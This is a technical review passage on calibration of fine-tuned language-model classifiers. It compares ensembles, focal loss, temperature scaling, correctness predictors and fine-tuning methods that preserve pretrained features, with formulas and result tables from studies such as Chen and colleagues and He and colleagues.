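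### Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and focal loss

Xiao and colleagues also tried four ways of correcting confidence on all ten models. Temperature scaling reduced ECE most, followed by Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles. The fourth method, which replaces the last layer's fixed weights with probability distributions, increased ECE.

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each step of training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on when the trained model makes predictions and averages the probabilities from several passes, here ten. The 2023 survey *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing* describes this as simulating an ensemble. Xiao and colleagues' real ensembles had five members each.

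Averaging lowers confidence only where the models disagree. If one copy gives entailment 95% and another gives it 5%, the average is 50%, but if both give 95%, the average is still 95%. An ensemble therefore corrects overconfidence only if its members make different mistakes. Xiao and colleagues suspect their models made similar mistakes because all five started from the same pretrained weights. Kim and colleagues' later result fits this, since their ensembles helped less when more training data had made the copies more alike.

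Combining different pretrained models could avoid the problem. In *Ensembling Finetuned Language Models for Text Classification*, Pineda Arango, Janowski and colleagues (2024) collected predictions from five large fine-tuned models on six datasets and found that combining them can improve performance, but better predictions do not guarantee better calibration. An ensemble of five also takes five times as much fine-tuning, and Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes takes ten times as much compute per prediction, while temperature scaling adds almost no compute.

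For training, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing cross-entropy with focal loss. If *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, the focal loss for one example is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma} \ln p.$$

With γ = 0, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. A larger γ reduces the weight of examples that the model already gets right with high confidence. According to *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023), focal loss was originally meant for datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) showed that it also reduces overconfidence.

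Inflating the logits of easy examples barely reduces focal loss. For example, the correct label for the soccer pair from SNLI has a probability of 0.947. Doubling the pair's logits would reduce cross-entropy by 0.052, but would reduce focal loss with γ = 3 by only 0.000008. An example at *p* = 0.5 has about 13 times the soccer pair's cross-entropy and about 10,000 times its focal loss.

Focal loss has a drawback similar to that of label smoothing. Mukhoti and colleagues note that it is not a proper loss in general, but say that minimising it still gives the right probabilities when the target assigns all the probability to one label. This holds for each example separately, but not for a large group of pairs that the network cannot tell apart. If 70% of those pairs are entailments and the rest are neutral, focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest when the classifier gives entailment a probability of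 56%. With unlimited data, the classifier would therefore be 14 points underconfident on that group. Focal loss helps when a finite training set would otherwise make the model overconfident by a similar amount.

Xiao and colleagues compared five losses, but only on the base version of BERT. Focal loss, with γ = 5 for examples with *p* below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest, gave a competitively low ECE both in-domain and out-of-domain. Label smoothing did better out-of-domain than in-domain. The Brier loss was one of the two worst, although Kim and colleagues found it the most helpful single penalty for RoBERTa on a few thousand examples. The comparison doesn't show whether focal loss would also be the best choice for the large models that Xiao and colleagues recommend.

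### Size and accuracy

Among Xiao and colleagues' models, those that made more errors out-of-domain also had a higher ECE. Dan and Roth's results show the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.93 between error rate and ECE across their six models trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI. Larger models may therefore be better calibrated on out-of-domain data simply because they are right more often.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a model gives every answer the same confidence *q*, and *q* is higher than its accuracy *a*, then

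$$\text{ECE} = q - a.$$

Any gain in accuracy then reduces ECE by the same amount, even if the model's confidence does not change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, use this example to argue that raw ECE is an unfair way to compare models of different accuracy. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a case close to this example. Small text-generating models stated a median confidence of 80% to 100% whatever their size, and ECE was lower in the larger models because their accuracy was closer to that level.

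If Dan and Roth's Tiny and Base models were both overconfident at every level on MNLI, each model's mean confidence was its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE), which gives 67% for Tiny and 77% for Base. Base was therefore about 10 points more confident than Tiny on these unfamiliar sentences, but it was better calibrated because it was also 22 points more accurate. On the in-domain film reviews of SST-2, Base was 14 points more confident than Tiny by the same calculation but only 11 points more accurate, so its ECE was higher.

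On MNLI, ALBERT was 4 points more accurate than Medium, but its ECE was 7 points lower. Accuracy therefore explains only part of the difference in ECE, and ALBERT must also have been less confident.

Yang and colleagues propose removing the effect of accuracy by reweighting the more accurate model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other model's. They tested this on pairs of text-generating models, such as the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Which model in a small and large pair was better calibrated changed in up to 53% of comparisons, depending on how they measured confidence and controlled for accuracy.

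Their reweighting can also penalise a model for high accuracy. Suppose a large model gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Reweighted to an accuracy of 70%, it appears 20 points overconfident, although its confidence matches its actual accuracy. The method can show whether a model assigns different confidence to its mistakes and its correct answers, but someone choosing a classifier for a particular source of text needs the ordinary ECE on that source.

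### Size in recent classifiers

Results for the medical BERT models in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* suggest that extra size stops improving calibration once accuracy levels off. Only the four-layer model, with 6 million parameters, was badly calibrated, and it was right 68.5% of the time. The six-layer model, with 15 million parameters, was right 94.6% of the time, and a further sixfold increase in size added only 1.3 points of accuracy.

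Stekel's six encoders, which choose from a list of possible answers, are the closest recent equivalent of Dan and Roth's comparison, and they point the other way:

| Parameters | Accuracy on 209 tasks | ECE on 209 tasks | ECE on 22 text-classification datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 42.8 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| 32 million | 44.8 | 12.5 | 2.2 |
| 68 million | 46.6 | 13.3 | 4.0 |
| 150 million | 47.5 | 17.4 | 8.6 |
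| 400 million | 51.0 | 16.4 | 5.9 |
| 1 billion | 53.9 | 19.1 | 4.9 |

Most of the 209 tasks were new to the models, yet the largest model had the highest ECE and the smallest had the lowest. The likely reason is that these tasks differed more from the training data than those in Dan and Roth's 2021 study. Dan and Roth tested each model on the task it was trained for, but with sentences from another source, and accuracy on MNLI rose by 22 points from Tiny to Base. On the 145 tasks that Stekel's models had never seen, a sixtyfold increase in size raised accuracy by only 8 points. If confidence rises with size in both cases, it rises more than accuracy does on the unfamiliar tasks.

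Stekel trained the smaller models partly to imitate larger ones. Any caution they learned this way seems not to explain the result, because a 32-million-parameter model trained without a teacher had almost the same ECE on another benchmark (12.7 points, compared with 12.3). Similarly, Roschewitz and colleagues found that, among image classifiers trained from scratch, calibration under distribution shift tended to get worse with size.

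The number of weights updated during fine-tuning can affect calibration more than the size of the model. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa on SNLI with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. In a single run, ECE was 1.8 points with ordinary fine-tuning and about 15 with LoRA. Mean confidence with LoRA was 76% to 80%, well below the accuracy RoBERTa usually reaches on SNLI, so the model was probably underconfident.

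Differences in calibration between models can also disappear after temperature scaling. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) compares fine-tuned encoders with three models that, like Stekel's, choose from a list of answers. In-domain, the encoders had an ECE of about 13 points and the other models 9 to 10, but after temperature scaling no difference was distinguishable from zero. Out-of-domain, the encoders' ECE was 20 to 23 points. A temperature fitted on labelled texts from the new source reduced it to about 6, while one fitted in-domain reduced it only to 10 to 12.

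## Tracking confidence while a model is fine-tuned

Most of the studies so far measured calibration once, after fine-tuning. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tracked RoBERTa and T5, a Google model that produces its answers as text, during fine-tuning. The models' confidence kept rising after their accuracy had levelled off, and Chen and colleagues used this to dispute the 2020 claim that such models are calibrated in-domain.

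### Six ways to fit a model more closely to its training data

Chen and colleagues trained the base versions of both models on film reviews (SST-2), natural language inference (MNLI), news topics and Yahoo topics. They put each text into a template with a blank, and the model learned to fill the blank with a word such as "good" or "bad". They measured ECE with 100 equal-mass bins and recorded mean confidence separately for right and wrong answers.

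The experiments varied six factors: the number of training examples, training steps and trainable parameters, the size of the model, whether it was pretrained, and the difficulty of the dataset. The results, presented only in charts, follow a common pattern. While a model is still learning the task, accuracy and confidence rise at different speeds, so ECE fluctuates. Once accuracy levels off, confidence keeps rising and ECE rises with it.

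Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 65% to 83% while its mean confidence rises from 70% to 85%. The difference shrinks from 5 points to 2. If accuracy then stays at 83% and confidence climbs to 95%, the difference grows to 12. Chen and colleagues found that the models became more confident in their wrong answers throughout both stages.

The late rise in ECE was clearest with more training steps or more trainable parameters. Training ran for up to about 4,000 steps on SST-2 and 225,000 on MNLI. If each step used 16 examples, that is nine or ten passes over either dataset, compared with at most three in Desai and Durrett's experiment.

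Researchers varied the number of trainable parameters by freezing the pretrained model and training only a small addition to it, either an adapter or a soft prompt. An adapter is a small layer inserted into the network. Larger adapters left accuracy about the same but raised confidence and ECE. A soft prompt is a short series of trainable vectors placed alongside the text. With longer soft prompts, accuracy and confidence rose almost together and ECE fell, probably because soft prompts are much weaker than adapters and these models still had something to learn.

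As the number of training examples grew from a very small number, T5's confidence dropped at first, while RoBERTa's rose from the start. Chen and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa adapts better to a handful of examples, since it was much more accurate with one, two or four per label.

The same pattern helps explain why studies of model size disagree. Larger versions of T5 had a lower ECE on SST-2 and MNLI, where they were also substantially more accurate. On Yahoo, accuracy had plateaued and larger versions of T5 and RoBERTa were only more confident, so their ECE was higher. Pretraining reduced ECE on SST-2 and the news topics but made little difference on MNLI and Yahoo. Similarly, Desai and Durrett found that the older networks they tested were at least as well calibrated on SNLI as BERT and RoBERTa.

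### Why confidence outruns accuracy

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, separate a model's calibration error on new data into two parts:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

This inequality always holds. It becomes informative through two regularities that they observed in image classifiers. ECE on the training examples stayed close to zero throughout training, even while the model still got many of them wrong. And the difference between the two ECEs was never larger than the difference between the two error rates. Together these give a rough rule:

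$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \;\lesssim\; \text{error}_{\text{test}} - \text{error}_{\text{train}}$$

A model that misclassifies 20% of training examples and 20% of test examples should therefore be well calibrated. One that misclassifies 10% of test examples but no training examples may have an ECE of up to 10 points. Carrell and colleagues say that both regularities have exceptions.

Their main experiment isolates the effect of repeating training images. They trained classifiers to tell cars from trucks, either on 10,000 images shown 100 times each or on a million images shown once each, so both took the same number of training steps. With fresh images, test ECE stayed at or below 5 points. With repeated images, it was just as low early on, when the model still got more than 20% of test images wrong. It then rose as the model memorized the training set, and ended close to the test error rate.

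After a model has fitted its training labels, larger logits still lower the training loss by raising the model's confidence. If confidence reaches 100% on every new example, ECE on those examples equals the error rate.

The theorem by Błasiok and colleagues, which ties calibration to how much a smooth adjustment of the probabilities could lower the loss on new data, helps to explain why training does not correct this. For the squared loss and two labels, they call the largest possible reduction the post-processing gap and prove that

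$$\text{smCE}^2 \;\le\; \text{post-processing gap} \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE},$$

where smCE, the smooth calibration error, is a relative of ECE that needs no bins. Suppose a classifier gives every answer 95% confidence and is right 85% of the time. Its smooth calibration error is 0.10, and lowering every confidence to 85% would reduce its squared loss by 0.01, exactly the minimum that the theorem allows.

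The same adjustment would reduce the classifier's cross-entropy on new examples from 0.493 to 0.423. But if the classifier gets all its training examples right, the adjustment would raise its cross-entropy on them from 0.051 to 0.163. Training minimises cross-entropy on the training examples, so it raises confidence even though lower confidence would reduce cross-entropy on new ones.

The theorem covers only two labels, and Błasiok and colleagues do not prove that ordinary training of a deep network meets its condition. However, a later study of much larger models, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), supports the idea. It extends the theory to language models that answer open questions, and measures confidence by sampling several answers to a question and counting how many have the same meaning. Models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were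 reliably calibrated after pretraining alone if they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Further training with reinforcement learning, which does not minimise a proper loss, systematically broke this calibration, as did having the model reason step by step before answering.

Fine-tuning large models can also end near Carrell and colleagues' limit. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice science questions. ECE was lowest early in fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. The table compares final ECE with the error rate, both in points. For a model that is overconfident at every level, the last column is 0% if it is calibrated and 100% if it is certain of every answer.

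| Study | Model and test data | Error rate | ECE | ECE as share of error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Llama3-8B, SciQ | 6.60 | 6.42 | 97% |
| | Llama3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 18.69 | 17.24 | 92% |
| | Llama3-8B, ARC-Easy | 7.19 | 6.54 | 91% |
| Chen and colleagues | RoBERTa, Amazon reviews | 9.10 | 7.28 | 80% |
| | T5, MNLI | 13.50 | 8.35 | 62% |
| Kong and colleagues | BERT, 15 newsgroups | 12.58 | 9.24 | 73% |
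| Desai and Durrett | RoBERTa, SNLI | 8.77 | 1.93 | 22% |
| | RoBERTa, SWAG | 17.55 | 1.76 | 10% |

Llama3-8B got almost a fifth of the ARC-Challenge questions wrong, with a mean confidence of about 98.5% in its answers. Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa was about as inaccurate on SWAG but had a tenth of the calibration error. The most likely reason is that RoBERTa was trained briefly on a large dataset, though the models and tasks also differ. A large dataset alone was not enough, since Chen and colleagues' T5 became clearly overconfident even with 373,067 training pairs from MNLI.

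### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Chen and colleagues accept that ECE is lower in-domain than out-of-domain, but they question whether this shows that the models are calibrated in-domain. They think in-domain ECE is low because the models are right most of the time and give nearly every answer high confidence.

Their own T5 illustrates the point. On MNLI it was right 86.5% of the time, with a mean confidence of 96.5% in its right answers and 84.1% in its wrong ones. Its overall mean confidence was therefore

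$$0.865 \times 96.5 + 0.135 \times 84.1 = 94.9\%.$$

T5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 8.35 points. Its ECE was also 8.35 points, so T5 was overconfident at essentially every confidence level. Anyone who accepted all answers above 80% confidence would have accepted many wrong ones.

A model can be well calibrated and still be highly confident in its wrong answers. A classifier that has 86.5% confidence in every answer and is right 86.5% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it looks worse than T5 on this measure because it is also 86.5% confident when it is wrong.

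A calibrated classifier's mean confidence equals its accuracy, so the part of T5's confidence in errors that comes from miscalibration can be worked out. If *a* is the accuracy and *g* the difference between mean confidence in right and wrong answers, a calibrated classifier's mean confidence in its errors is

$$a\,(1-g).$$

T5 was 12.4 points more confident when right than when wrong. A calibrated classifier with the same accuracy and difference would still be 75.8% confident when wrong, so only 8.3 points of T5's 84.1% confidence on wrong answers are overconfidence. The rest reflects how poorly its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

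Better separation of right answers from wrong ones would lower the mean confidence in errors without any change in calibration. Suppose a classifier gives 80% of its answers a confidence of 95% and the other 20% a confidence of 52.5%, and each group is right as often as its confidence implies. Its accuracy is again 86.5%, but its mean confidence in its errors is only 65%. Calibration alone does not require low confidence in wrong predictions, although Chen and colleagues write that a calibrated model should have it.

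Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, make the same distinction through the loss:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{calibration error} + \text{refinement error}$$

Any proper loss can be split into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part that the best possible adjustment of the probabilities would remove, and refinement error is the rest. With the Brier score, the classifier that always gives 86.5% has a refinement error of 0.117, and the one with two groups has 0.088. Both have a calibration error of zero.

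The objection also fits Chen and colleagues' models better than Desai and Durrett's 2020 models. If their RoBERTa had given nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%, its ECE would have been almost 18 points on SWAG and almost 9 on SNLI. Its ECE was below 2 on both, so its average confidence must have been close to its accuracy. Desai and Durrett did not report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so their models' confidence may have separated the two no better than T5's did.

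The late rise in ECE is real miscalibration, but much of it can be corrected in-domain. Temperature scaling cut ECE on MNLI from 8.35 points to 2.75 for T5, and from 9.50 to 0.90 for RoBERTa. T5's confidence fell to 74.2% in its wrong answers and to 91.6% in its right ones. Label smoothing had a similar effect on both. Averaging an ensemble of models left T5's ECE almost unchanged, at 8.28 points.

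In Berta and colleagues' experiments, calibration error and refinement error reached their minimums at different points in fine-tuning, so stopping at the lowest validation loss minimized neither. They recommend applying temperature scaling after each pass through the training data and keeping the model with the lowest validation loss after scaling. Stopping at the lowest ECE could discard a model that separates the classes better and needs only a new temperature to correct its confidence.

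How well confidence separates right from wrong answers can also change abruptly during fine-tuning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports an experiment with ten passes of fine-tuning, using a measure of this separation on which random confidences score 0 and ideal ones score 1. The score dropped by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next. The best way to compute confidence could also depend on the number of passes.

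### HANS, ANLI and other new sources

Chen and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on datasets they had not trained on, including two designed to be difficult for inference models. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS to detect models that base their predictions on the form of the sentences. Such a model might predict that one sentence implies another whenever the second is made only of words from the first. "The lawyer was thanked by the student" contains every word of "The lawyer thanked the student" but does not imply it. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, trained on MNLI, did very poorly on HANS.

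*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool a model over three rounds. The researchers trained a new model after each round, so the examples became harder.

These are the results for T5, with accuracy and confidence in per cent and ECE in points. The temperatures come from in-domain data:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
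|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI | 86.50 | 94.85 | 8.35 | 2.75 |
| | HANS | 55.06 | 92.36 | 37.30 | 28.93 |
| | ANLI | 31.31 | 85.58 | 54.27 | 44.17 |
| Amazon food reviews | The same | 91.00 | 95.65 | 4.86 | 1.39 |
| | Film reviews (SST-5) | 69.73 | 82.78 | 13.52 | 4.94 |
| | Tweets (SemEval) | 55.03 | 76.83 | 21.75 | 10.37 |
| Online comments (Civil) | The same | 86.08 | 94.23 | 7.74 | 3.16 |
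| | Forum posts (Hate Speech) | 75.52 | 92.54 | 17.23 | 11.13 |
| | Tweets (Implicit Hate) | 60.64 | 89.68 | 28.83 | 21.38 |

The study's text reports an accuracy of 30.53% and a confidence of 93.77% for T5 on ANLI, but its table gives different figures.

T5 did only slightly better than random guessing on HANS, which has two labels, but its confidence was barely lower than on MNLI. It was about as confident in its wrong answers (90.3%) as in its right ones (94.0%). A model that relies on overlapping words would be highly confident on HANS, because the sentences look like easy cases of entailment. The larger models that Delaunay tested in 2026 were much better calibrated on HANS.

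On ANLI, T5 and RoBERTa both did worse than random guessing among three labels, and both were more confident when wrong than when right (86.4% versus 83.8% for T5, and 91.9% versus 88.7% for RoBERTa). RoBERTa's ECE was 61 points. Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because the more confident answers are, on average, slightly more likely to be wrong.

Part of T5's 54-point error on ANLI comes from selecting the hardest cases, since examples that fool one language model often fool another. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier, if tested only on its own mistakes, would have zero accuracy and an ECE equal to its average confidence in them, which was 65% in the two-group example. T5's error on ANLI is therefore a poor guide to how it would behave on ordinary sentences from a new newspaper.

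The sentiment and toxicity results are closer to ordinary use. ECE still rose on all four new sources, but temperature scaling removed about half of it or more on the two sentiment sources (film reviews and tweets) and roughly a quarter to a third on the two hate-speech sources. The Implicit Hate tweets avoid openly hateful words, so a model trained to recognise such words may miss these tweets with high confidence, much as T5 was confidently wrong on HANS.

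Chen and colleagues also gave the models strings of 20 random words, which have no right answer. T5's mean confidence was 84.5% after training on SST-2 and 57.0% after training on Yahoo. They attribute the difference to Yahoo being harder. The number of labels could also explain part of it, because the lowest possible top probability is 50% with SST-2's two labels and 10% with Yahoo's ten.

### Training a model to predict whether an answer is right

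Temperature scaling and label smoothing lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Chen and colleagues compared them with methods that learn from examples of the classifier's mistakes. They ran the fine-tuned model on held-out labelled texts and recorded whether each prediction was right. They trained a second T5 to read the text together with the prediction and answer "True" or "False", and used its probability of "True" in place of the original confidence.

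| Test data | Accuracy | Ordinary confidence, right / wrong | Ordinary ECE | Correctness predictor, right / wrong | Predictor's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 91.0 | 97.0 / 82.1 | 4.9 | 77.0 / 3.4 | 20.7 |
| SST-5 | 69.7 | 87.7 / 71.7 | 13.5 | 42.3 / 19.0 | 38.7 |
| MNLI | 86.5 | 96.5 / 84.1 | 8.4 | 84.7 / 45.8 | 12.2 |
| HANS | 55.1 | 94.0 / 90.3 | 37.3 | 80.9 / 76.0 | 35.3 |
| ANLI | 31.3 | 83.8 / 86.4 | 54.3 | 34.2 / 45.1 | 38.7 |

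On the Amazon reviews, confidence in wrong answers fell from 82.1% to 3.4%, while ECE rose from 4.9 points to 20.7. The predictor separates right answers from wrong ones far better than the original confidence did, but it is severely underconfident, with a mean confidence of 70% for a classifier that is right 91% of the time.

Judging by the figures, most of its outputs seem to be close to 0 or 100%. If all of them were, a user who trusted it would reject about 30% of the answers. This would catch nearly all the errors, but about seven in ten of the rejected answers would be right. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does compared with the effort of checking an answer.

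The training data are a likely cause of the underconfidence. Chen and colleagues discarded examples until right and wrong predictions were equally common, but on the Amazon reviews right predictions are ten times as common as wrong ones. An output of 50%, learned from balanced data, should correspond to a probability of 91% on the real reviews. A standard formula can convert one into the other:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{1-a}$$

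Here *p* is the predictor's output, *a* the classifier's accuracy and *p′* the corrected confidence. Chen and colleagues report no results with such a correction, which would probably not remove all the error. On a balanced sample of Amazon answers, the predictor's mean confidence would be about 40%, still below the correct 50%.

A simpler predictor, a small network that took the fine-tuned T5's internal representation as input instead of the text, did not work. On the Amazon reviews, it gave right and wrong answers the same mean confidence, 91.3%, so it was useless for finding errors, even though that average almost exactly matched T5's accuracy.

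Training T5 to judge its own answers worked about as well as training a separate model to judge them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the labelled examples of mistakes, not from any special access a model has to its own uncertainty. When they taught T5 to judge its answers only after it had learned the original task, it became less accurate at that task, falling from 86.1% to 75.3% on Civil Comments. Alternating between the two tasks, or training on both at once, avoided the loss.

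The method needs a lot of labelled text. For the Amazon reviews, Chen and colleagues had 78,741 held-out examples, more than three times as many as they used to train the classifier. The separate T5's confidence in wrong answers fell from 39% with a small part of these to below 5% with more. They acknowledge that someone with limited data would have to divide it between the classifier and the separate T5. Training the classifier on the extra examples might have made it more accurate, but they did not compare the two uses.

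The predictors were much less helpful on HANS and ANLI. On HANS, the second T5 was almost as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, probably because the same word overlap misled it too. On ANLI, it was 11 points more confident in wrong answers. Its mean confidence there, 41.7%, was only about 10 points above the accuracy, but its ECE was 38.7 points, so its confidence must have been far too high for some answers and far too low for others. Chen and colleagues take the large drop in average confidence on new data as a sign that the predictors estimate uncertainty more clearly, but on ANLI that drop did not help to find the errors.

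### When new data improve calibration

Desai and Durrett's models were less accurate on all their new datasets. Chen and colleagues therefore tried the opposite, training on DynaSent, a sentiment dataset that people had built to be challenging, and testing on easier reviews:

| Model | Test data | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | DynaSent (in-domain) | 78.61 | 94.56 | 17.10 | 0.95 |
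| | Amazon | 85.47 | 97.84 | 12.48 | 2.54 |
| | DSC | 87.93 | 97.23 | 9.30 | 2.99 |
| T5 | DynaSent (in-domain) | 78.45 | 86.83 | 8.38 | 1.02 |
| | Amazon | 86.57 | 95.28 | 8.71 | 3.36 |
| | DSC | 90.00 | 94.40 | 4.48 | 0.78 |

RoBERTa was better calibrated on both new sources than on the data it had trained for. Its confidence on DynaSent was already 94.6%, which left little room for it to rise. On the Amazon reviews, its accuracy was 7 points higher than on DynaSent but its confidence was only 3 points higher, so the gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller.

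The tables in Chen and colleagues' paper include exceptions to their statement that ECE fell across all methods. T5's confidence had more room to rise, and on the Amazon reviews it rose by 8.5 points while accuracy rose by 8.1, so ECE went up slightly. After temperature scaling on in-domain data, ECE was higher on the new source in three of the four cases. The shift therefore improved calibration mainly where a model had started out very overconfident.

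Calibration can also get worse on easier text. Xiao and colleagues' models, trained on MNLI, were worse calibrated on SNLI, which has easier sentences. The change in calibration depends on whether accuracy rises by more than confidence.

After fine-tuning on ARC-Easy, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 6.54 points on ARC-Easy and 18.25 on the harder ARC-Challenge. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned it on ARC-Challenge instead, its ECE on ARC-Challenge was still 17.24 points. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from the questions being harder, and only about one point from distribution shift.

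## Fine-tuning that keeps what pretraining learned

During pretraining, RoBERTa learns to assign probabilities to masked words. He, Chen and Zhu (2023) argue in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* that these probabilities are well calibrated, and that fine-tuning makes the model overconfident by erasing part of what it learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. If they are right about the cause, fine-tuning methods that preserve more of the pretrained model should give better calibrated confidence, especially on unfamiliar text.

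### Calibration on masked words

He et al. tested RoBERTa-base before fine-tuning by masking 15%, 30% or 50% of the tokens in seven collections of text. They compared the probability the model gave its top guess for each masked token with how often those guesses were right. One collection, WikiText-103, consists of Wikipedia articles, which RoBERTa had also seen in pretraining. The other six are Desai and Durrett's datasets without their labels. For comparison, the last column gives the ECE of RoBERTa's label predictions after ordinary fine-tuning on SNLI, QQP or SWAG.

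| Text | 15% masked | 30% masked | 50% masked | Label predictions after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 3.89 | 3.73 | 4.30 | – |
| SNLI | 2.99 | 3.65 | 5.80 | 2.21 |
| QQP | 4.23 | 4.74 | 6.19 | 2.44 |
| SWAG | 5.67 | 5.86 | 6.88 | 1.38 |
| MNLI | 2.68 | 3.61 | 5.65 | 4.06 |
| TwitterPPDB | 7.52 | 8.45 | 10.12 | 10.09 |
| HellaSWAG | 3.18 | 3.44 | 4.82 | 8.80 |

The pretrained model's calibration errors on masked words are fairly low for a model that chooses from about 50,000 tokens, and masking half the text instead of 15% adds at most 3 points. The fine-tuned classifier was better calibrated than this on the three in-domain datasets and worse on the three out-of-domain ones, so any calibration lost in fine-tuning shows up only out-of-domain. The comparison is loose, though, because filling in a word and judging a pair of sentences are different tasks.

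As a second piece of evidence, He and colleagues tracked RoBERTa's mean confidence during fine-tuning on QQP. It rose on QQP, on the tweets of TwitterPPDB and on Wikipedia passages. Confidence was highest on the Wikipedia passages throughout, and reached nearly 100% there after three passes over the training data, although no label is clearly right for such text. In two-dimensional plots of RoBERTa's internal representations, the three sources are separate before fine-tuning and mixed together afterwards. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned model can no longer detect unfamiliar text and lower its confidence in response.

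### Three ways to stay close to the pretrained model

The simplest method adds a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights to the training loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2$$

Here *w* is the current weights, *w*₀ the pretrained weights and λ the penalty strength. Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight toward zero. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.8 to 0.9, ordinary weight decay adds 0.405λ to the loss, while the new penalty adds only 0.005λ because it depends on the change in the weight.

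Mixout, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2020, resets each parameter to its pretrained value with a fixed probability at each training step. When He and colleagues tried probabilities from 10% to 90%, they settled on 90% for all three tasks, so the network has to work with mostly pretrained weights at every step.

The third method, joint training, keeps RoBERTa practising its old task. At each step the model processes a batch of labelled examples and a batch of unlabelled text with some tokens masked, and training reduces a weighted sum of the two losses. The unlabelled text is either the task's own text or Wikipedia articles. In the Wikipedia version, the original RoBERTa also acts as a teacher. Suppose the masked word in "The men are playing ___" was "chess", but the original model gives "football" 40% and "chess" 5%. The model being fine-tuned then learns to reproduce all of those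 probabilities instead of learning that "chess" was the answer. With this addition, the combined loss to minimise, averaged over the training texts, is

$$-\ln q(y \mid x) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i \in M} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_0(u_i) \,\|\, p(u_i)\bigr) \;+\; \beta\, \lVert f(x) \rVert$$

The first term is cross-entropy on a labelled text *x* with label *y*. In the second, *M* is the set of masked positions in an unlabelled text *u*, and *p*₀ and *p* are the original and current models' probabilities for the possible tokens at those positions. The third term penalises large values in the representation *f(x)*, which has much the same effect as raising the temperature. The weight α ranged from 0.3 to 4, depending on the task.

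He et al. also tested adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning (which adds trainable vectors to the attention layers), all of which leave the pretrained weights frozen.

### Accuracy and calibration on the three dataset pairs

All the models trained for three passes, and the figures are averages over five runs. The last row gives Desai and Durrett's results for 10% label smoothing alone. These are the ECEs, with each in-domain dataset followed by its out-of-domain partner:

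| Method | SNLI | MNLI | QQP | TwitterPPDB | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.21 | 4.06 | 2.44 | 10.09 | 1.38 | 8.80 |
| Adapters | 1.32 | 1.98 | 1.37 | 9.84 | 3.25 | 11.13 |
| LoRA | 1.28 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 8.55 | 5.12 | 4.38 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.68 | 1.53 | 1.46 | 8.02 | 4.20 | 5.76 |
| Penalty on distance | 1.71 | 0.87 | 1.25 | 8.01 | 1.29 | 8.21 |
| Mixout | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 5.75 | 0.78 | 7.52 |
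| Joint training, task text | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.57 | 6.49 | 0.91 | 7.64 |
| Joint training, Wikipedia and teacher | 1.09 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 1.94 | 5.23 |
| The same with 1–5% label smoothing | 1.48 | 1.90 | 0.77 | 2.21 | 1.20 | 1.62 |
| Label smoothing alone | 6.38 | 4.50 | 6.11 | 8.91 | 8.81 | 2.14 |

And these are the accuracies of He and colleagues' models:

| Method | SNLI | MNLI | QQP | TwitterPPDB | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
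|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.89 | 79.87 | 91.26 | 86.15 | 83.98 | 42.99 |
| Adapters | 91.30 | 79.17 | 90.18 | 85.63 | 82.37 | 43.94 |
| LoRA | 89.86 | 77.52 | 88.54 | 85.51 | 80.01 | 43.17 |
| Prefix tuning | 89.08 | 76.09 | 87.67 | 85.26 | 80.66 | 42.86 |
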